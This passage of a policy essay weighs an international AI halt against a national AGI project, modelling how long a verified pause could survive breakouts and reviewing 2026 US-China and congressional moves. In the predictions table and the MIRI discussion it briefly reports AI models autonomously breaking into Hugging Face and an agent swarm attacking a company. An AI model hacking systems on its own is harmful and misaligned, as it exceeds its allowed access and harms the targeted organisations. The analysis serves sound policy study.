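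As the window shrinks, inspectors need to search more intensively to keep that chance at 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, the cost exceeds the gain once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Both countries could keep the pause until |
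|---|---|
| Main example | month 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it could never start |
| A country needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | it could never start |

Safety research helps because it makes a pause more valuable, so both countries are willing to give up more to protect it. Even before these dates, both might still race if each expected the other to.

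Gan calls the dates boundaries that follow from the chosen inputs and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates should not be read as forecasts. Gan also discloses that Claude helped derive the algebra and write the code, and that Gan directed and checked this work. The more reliable result is that the window shrinks whenever usable compute grows during a pause, because this holds whatever values are given to each outcome.

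The only punishment for a breach in Gan's model is to start racing again, which is awkward for people who fear AI most. In one variation, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the scenario Gan borrowed for the main calibration, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

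MIRI and the AI Futures Project would avoid this by threatening to sabotage or destroy the violator's data centres. If a cheater who was caught ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, inspectors would need only a 22 percent chance of catching it in time, and the halt in the main example would last about two and a half years instead of a year and a half. The threat works only if the violator believes its rival would attack.

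#### Testing Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's main example. The comparison probably makes Plan A look better than it should, because the two countries would have been advancing together and would be about equal. A cheater would therefore be ahead from its first day, and the important question is how big a lead it needs before the other country can no longer recover.

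If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement could never start. If it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it takes 18 months, the full time in Gan's model between automating programmers and surpassing human scientists in every field, the agreement lasts until month 22.8. Extending Gan's formula to the end of the fifth year gives a response window of about one month, even in the 18-month case. Monitoring would have to cost about a seventh of what Gan assumes.

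Plan A has advantages that these calculations leave out. Inspectors would have had six years of practice before the pause began, which might make monitoring much cheaper. Each country's new data centres would be built where its rival could destroy them, so a cheater might have only its hidden chips, whereas a cheater in Gan's model uses a share of everything its country has built. The equal countries in Gan's model also pause at an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's would, so the model does not describe the 2035 pause directly. It does give a reason to doubt that the pause would last five years, and it shows what the designers would have to get right.

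The model also supports Tom Davidson's suggestion that a deal should limit new chips. If compute stopped growing, the window would no longer shrink for this reason. MIRI's draft would let its council cap annual chip production for a similar reason. But better algorithms would shrink the window in much the same way, so a cap on chips would also need a limit on research.

### Chips that cannot train

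Capping chip production would also limit useful services, such as running today's models for more people. Factories could avoid this by making chips that run existing models but can't train new ones. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the projects that need an early start. An October 2026 proposal would allow no other new AI chips, which could support a decade-long pause, according to the proposal.

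Gan's model shows the appeal of chips that can run AI models but not train them. AI chips typically last only a few years, so if every replacement were of this kind, the world's capacity to train new models would shrink every year instead of doubling every six months. The window for responding to a breach might then stay open or even grow.

MIRI's researchers had already described several difficulties with their own plan in 2025. The most serious is the stock of existing chips. Scher and colleagues are concerned with the absolute number of chips outside monitoring, even if new production soon makes them a tiny share of the total. If 13,000 old H100s are enough for a dangerous run, they are still enough after factories have made millions of harmless chips. A government could also make old chips last longer by storing them and using them only for a breakout.

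Inference can be dangerous too. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer, without training larger ones. Automated AI researchers also run on inference, so a large supply of inference-only chips could power millions of them. They might then discover how to train a powerful model on a few old chips.

It would also be hard to make the restriction permanent. Training and inference use much the same arithmetic, and in practice they differ mainly in how much data the chips exchange. A determined government's engineers might add faster connections or invent training methods that exchange less data. Secure designs would take years, which is too slow if AI systems automate AI research in 2027.

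A decade-long pause looks plausible only if governments also track the old chips and restrict research. Inspections would still be needed then, but inference-only chips could make them much cheaper.

### When a breakout would be decisive

A breakout decides the future only if the cheater is already close to superintelligence. If a few months of extra work on existing models would be enough to reach it, inspectors would have very little time. If it would take a hundred times more compute than today's largest models and several years of experiments, other countries could make many mistakes and still catch the cheater. Supporters of a halt can't rely on the longer estimate, because part of their case for a halt is that nobody knows how far away superintelligence is.

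The cheater must also be able to use its lead before it loses it. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The cheater's temporary lead therefore matters only if it is valuable in itself. Aschenbrenner thinks it is, but James Fearon's doubts about defeating a nuclear power apply even more strongly here, since a cheater has to build its weapons in secret or in a hurry.

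A further assumption is that the cheater would control what it built. The government most likely to cheat is the one most confident of this, and it might be wrong. One such mistake would kill everyone, so MIRI needs stricter inspection than deterrence requires. In Gan's main example, monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would still miss 68 percent of breakouts. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times what the two countries would be willing to pay.

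Finally, the others must be unable or unwilling to interfere. Aschenbrenner says little about this in his footnote, where the only answer he gives to a violator is having weapons of one's own. A government that could destroy a data centre within days of finding it would need much less warning than one that had to overtake the violator. The threat of such a strike is believable against a small country, but striking China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so a leader might tolerate the breach instead.

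Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore considerably weaker against an early halt that freezes chips and algorithms, so that a country breaking it would still have far to go, than against a late halt between two near-equal powers that keep improving both. Governments would have to start an early halt before most of them were convinced they needed it.

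## Could either plan be set up before the deadline?

A government that doubts the danger is unlikely to start an early halt and just as unlikely to spend trillions of dollars on a national project. Yet each camp thinks the other's plan is the unrealistic one.

### What a frightened government would do

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty partly because climate treaties have done badly. He also expects that leaders who come to fear superintelligence will fear falling behind.

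He has more faith in Washington, which he expects to start taking AI seriously as suddenly as it did Covid. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he recalls that the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows just before the shutdown. With AI, he expects that most leading scientists will first agree that AGI is close, then a frightening demonstration will convince everyone else, and officials will begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project.

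Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. But they reply that leaders who understood the risk would find the political will, and they wanted governments to have a plan ready when that happened.

Both camps are therefore waiting for the same awakening, but they disagree about what governments would do next. Covid gives each of them some support. Aschenbrenner emphasises the trillions that Congress spent, but governments also ordered people to stop working, travelling and meeting within a few weeks, at enormous economic cost. A halt would need similar orders. However, a country could protect its own hospitals by locking down regardless of what its neighbours did, whereas a country that stops AI development alone gains only months. International agreement also took much longer than lockdowns, as members of the World Health Organization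 did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the first lockdowns.

The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for Aschenbrenner, but the president then received different advice. Einstein's letter warned Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb, and for a government that believed the warning, the obvious response was to build one first. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more government oversight, and Trump was resisting them, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An official who took their requests seriously would have little reason to want the country to build faster, unless China seemed about to overtake it.

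Neither camp's prediction is easy to disprove. If a government does nothing, both can say that it hasn't woken up yet.

### How long comparable efforts took

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If they are right, governments had about thirteen months left in early December 2026 to set up either plan. Most earlier efforts of this size took longer.

| Effort | Began | Result | Time |
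|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from Einstein's letter | August 1939 | First bomb test, July 1945 | Almost six years |
| Manhattan Project, from the full-scale launch | December 1941 | First bomb test, July 1945 | Three years and seven months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Moscow talks, July 1963 | In force, October 1963 | Under three months |
| START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons | Talks in 1982 | Signed in July 1991 | Nine years |

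If a national AGI project began in January 2027 and took as long as the Manhattan Project did from its full-scale launch, it would finish in August 2030. It could go faster, because the laboratories and data centres already exist. It might go slower if it lacked the Manhattan Project's wartime support. The United States entered the Second World War within days of approving the bomb project, and few people questioned the cost after that.

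Security would probably be the slowest part of setting up a government project. Harris and Harris concluded that setting up and securing one "wouldn't be easy", and some of the weaknesses they found in data centres would take years to fix. Aschenbrenner also wants officials to have a couple of years to prepare. The government could perhaps take charge of the laboratories before the end of 2027, but it probably couldn't make them safe from Chinese spies by then.

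START I is a discouraging precedent for a halt because it took nine years of intermittent negotiation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, mentions this in a note on how separate treaties cover different parts of the nuclear problem.

The test ban is more encouraging. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and less than a year later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Moscow talks took less than two weeks. Diplomats had already spent almost five years on a wider ban, so they knew the options. This supports MIRI's decision to draft an agreement before anyone is ready to sign it.

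But the negotiators finished quickly because they left underground tests out of the ban. Earlier talks had failed largely over how many inspections each country would allow, and the treaty didn't need inspections because each side could detect the other kinds of test with its own equipment. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

A similarly quick AI agreement would cover only what countries can see from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. That could slow the growth of compute, but it would leave out secret clusters, research and the use of existing chips, and MIRI thinks a halt has to cover all three.

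### Steps towards restraint

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but it is unclear whether it did.

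In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. Neither has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

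Even a strict version of that understanding would not restrict the race to build a superintelligence, since a country could keep people in charge of every missile and still build one. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition with China and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

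At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good" and said his government would be careful with its "bad elements" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). This comes close to rejecting MIRI's plan outright, but it might leave room for a deal between the two presidents, since Trump was negotiating with Xi about AI on the same trip.

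The deadline leaves much less room for the United Nations. On 23 September, heads of AI companies urged the UN to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Only the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member, and the United States and China can each veto them.

#### Congress

The closest thing to a halt in American politics is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced that same week. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling. During the pause, companies could not train or modify such systems, or release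 new ones.

The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. It would cover AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, and anyone who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would bind only developers in the United States, so it also calls for international agreements to stop developers elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

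The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause and a ban should be at the top of her party's agenda. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI 'catastrophe for humanity'*.

Those election results don't show that voters want a halt. Voters also rejected data centres in many ballot measures, but Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash largely to electricity prices, noise and pollution. Ansari doesn't lead a committee, and her support for a ban doesn't make it party policy. Even if both chambers passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Unless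 he changes his mind, a ban is unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

But warnings from inside the industry are getting stronger. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the deterrence plan and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, though he did not call for a ban. Ansari reposted his essay and said that action "can't wait until 2027".

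### Steps towards a national effort

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force coordinates the administration's AI policy but does not build AI, as Aschenbrenner's project would. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. It plans to consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

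Clayton described the government's role as "the cop on the beat" in an interview two weeks later. He wants companies to answer for what their AI agents do, and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents sending the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests, as MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He also said he did not want to hold companies back.

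The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to stop foreign governments and criminals from compromising American AI. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's concerns about espionage. But the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said when he announced it that "SI development will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That suggests the administration has no plan to take over the laboratories.

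The Genesis Mission, Trump's 2025 programme to use AI for science in government laboratories, does not put the government in charge of building AGI either. The administration has also ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models.

Export controls have moved back towards what Aschenbrenner wanted. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies had been renting them. With a licence, China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips.

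#### The voluntary accord

Trump's main response to the summer's incidents was an agreement that fits neither plan. In late September he met the heads of leading AI companies, who signed voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". The commitments include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They do not limit how powerful a model a company may train, and the companies remain separate competitors.

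An accord like this could still become stronger. Clayton has said the government must make sure the commitments lead to action, and a later law could make the audits compulsory. Audits would help either plan because both need officials who know what the laboratories are doing.

### Scoring the predictions

Both camps made political predictions that can be compared with this record, although several of them have no date.

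| Prediction | Deadline | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: AI gives a frightening demonstration, perhaps by hacking on its own | None | Correct. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Aschenbrenner: the mood in Washington turns sombre | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly correct. Some lawmakers are alarmed, but the president is not |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project is under way | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No sign of one, but two years remain |
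| Aschenbrenner: the US and China do not agree on a safety treaty during the race | None | Correct so far |
| Scher and colleagues: governments might accept smaller first steps | None | Partly correct. The two countries have a dialogue but no limits or joint checks |
| Scher and colleagues: leaders who understood the risk would agree to a halt | None | Untested |

Aschenbrenner was right that an alarming incident would bring the national security agencies into AI policy, but less accurate about what they would do. Officials responded by discussing incident reports and legal responsibility, and the boldest bill in Congress would stop advanced AI development instead of funding it. This does not refute him, because he expected the government to be late, and an alarm about China might have a different effect from one about runaway software.

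He also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI laboratories would help trigger a government project. Something similar happened in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The scandal led to arguments inside the administration about chip exports, but no public move towards a merged laboratory. This is only a partial test, because Nvidia designs chips and does not run a frontier laboratory.

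MIRI's record is harder to judge. Its researchers admitted in 2025 that political will was missing, and it is still missing in the White House. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the first steps of MIRI's staged agreement, but MIRI also wanted each country to begin tracking its chips at that stage. The Sanders bill is a better sign for MIRI, because politicians are proposing a halt for roughly the same reasons it does. But a swarm of AI agents attacking a real company did not persuade the president, so supporters of a halt need to explain what would.

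Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. The new Congress also meets in January, and the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due around 1 February. Any of these could change the situation before the end of 2027, the date that matters most on the fastest forecasts.

### Steps both plans need

Some preparations would be useful under either plan, so a government could begin them before it chose.

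Security at the laboratories is the clearest example of something both plans need. A national project needs it to protect its lead, and a halt needs it because a government or criminal group with stolen weights could continue development in secret with far fewer chips. Vetting staff, guarding data centres and adding the cheap physical protections that Harris and Harris describe would serve both plans.

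Tracking chips would also help both plans. Supporters of a national project want to track chips to stop smuggling, and treaty inspectors would start from the same records. The rules of 16 November should give American officials more information about who rents chips abroad, but they don't create a list of the chips inside the United States, which China would want to see before signing a treaty.

Both plans also need officials who understand AI. The leaders of a national project would have to decide whether an ambiguous test result justified a delay, and treaty inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden training run. Hiring and training these people takes time, and the laboratories compete for them. Compulsory incident reporting would give officials some practice and might show them sooner that one of the two plans was necessary.

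Both plans also need results from alignment research to end well. A national project needs them within months, while a halt could allow more time.

### Steps that work against each other

The two plans conflict most obviously over secrecy. Both allow guards and background checks, but only the national project allows a government to hide a data centre's size, location or purpose. Under MIRI's draft, foreign inspectors could arrive within 24 hours, and they would need to know how many chips a site holds and what the chips are doing. Companies could keep their model weights secret from the inspectors. A government that might later want a treaty should therefore build data centres that outsiders can inspect without seeing the weights. This is much harder to arrange once a site is running as a secret military facility.

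Export controls slow China down and leave fewer chips for inspectors to find later, but they also make the United States look less like a partner. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted there, thinks China badly wants to stop further controls. Washington could use that as leverage, for example by offering to sell more chips if they went into monitored data centres. That would mean relaxing the controls, which a government intent on winning the race would not do.

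Building data centres as fast as possible creates a similar problem. It gives a national project more compute, but it also gives both countries more compute to use in a breakout from a later halt, which would leave less time to respond. Each country will also judge the other's promises by what the other is building. If Trump doubled the size of American training clusters while proposing a halt, Xi would have good reason to think the offer was meant to slow only China.
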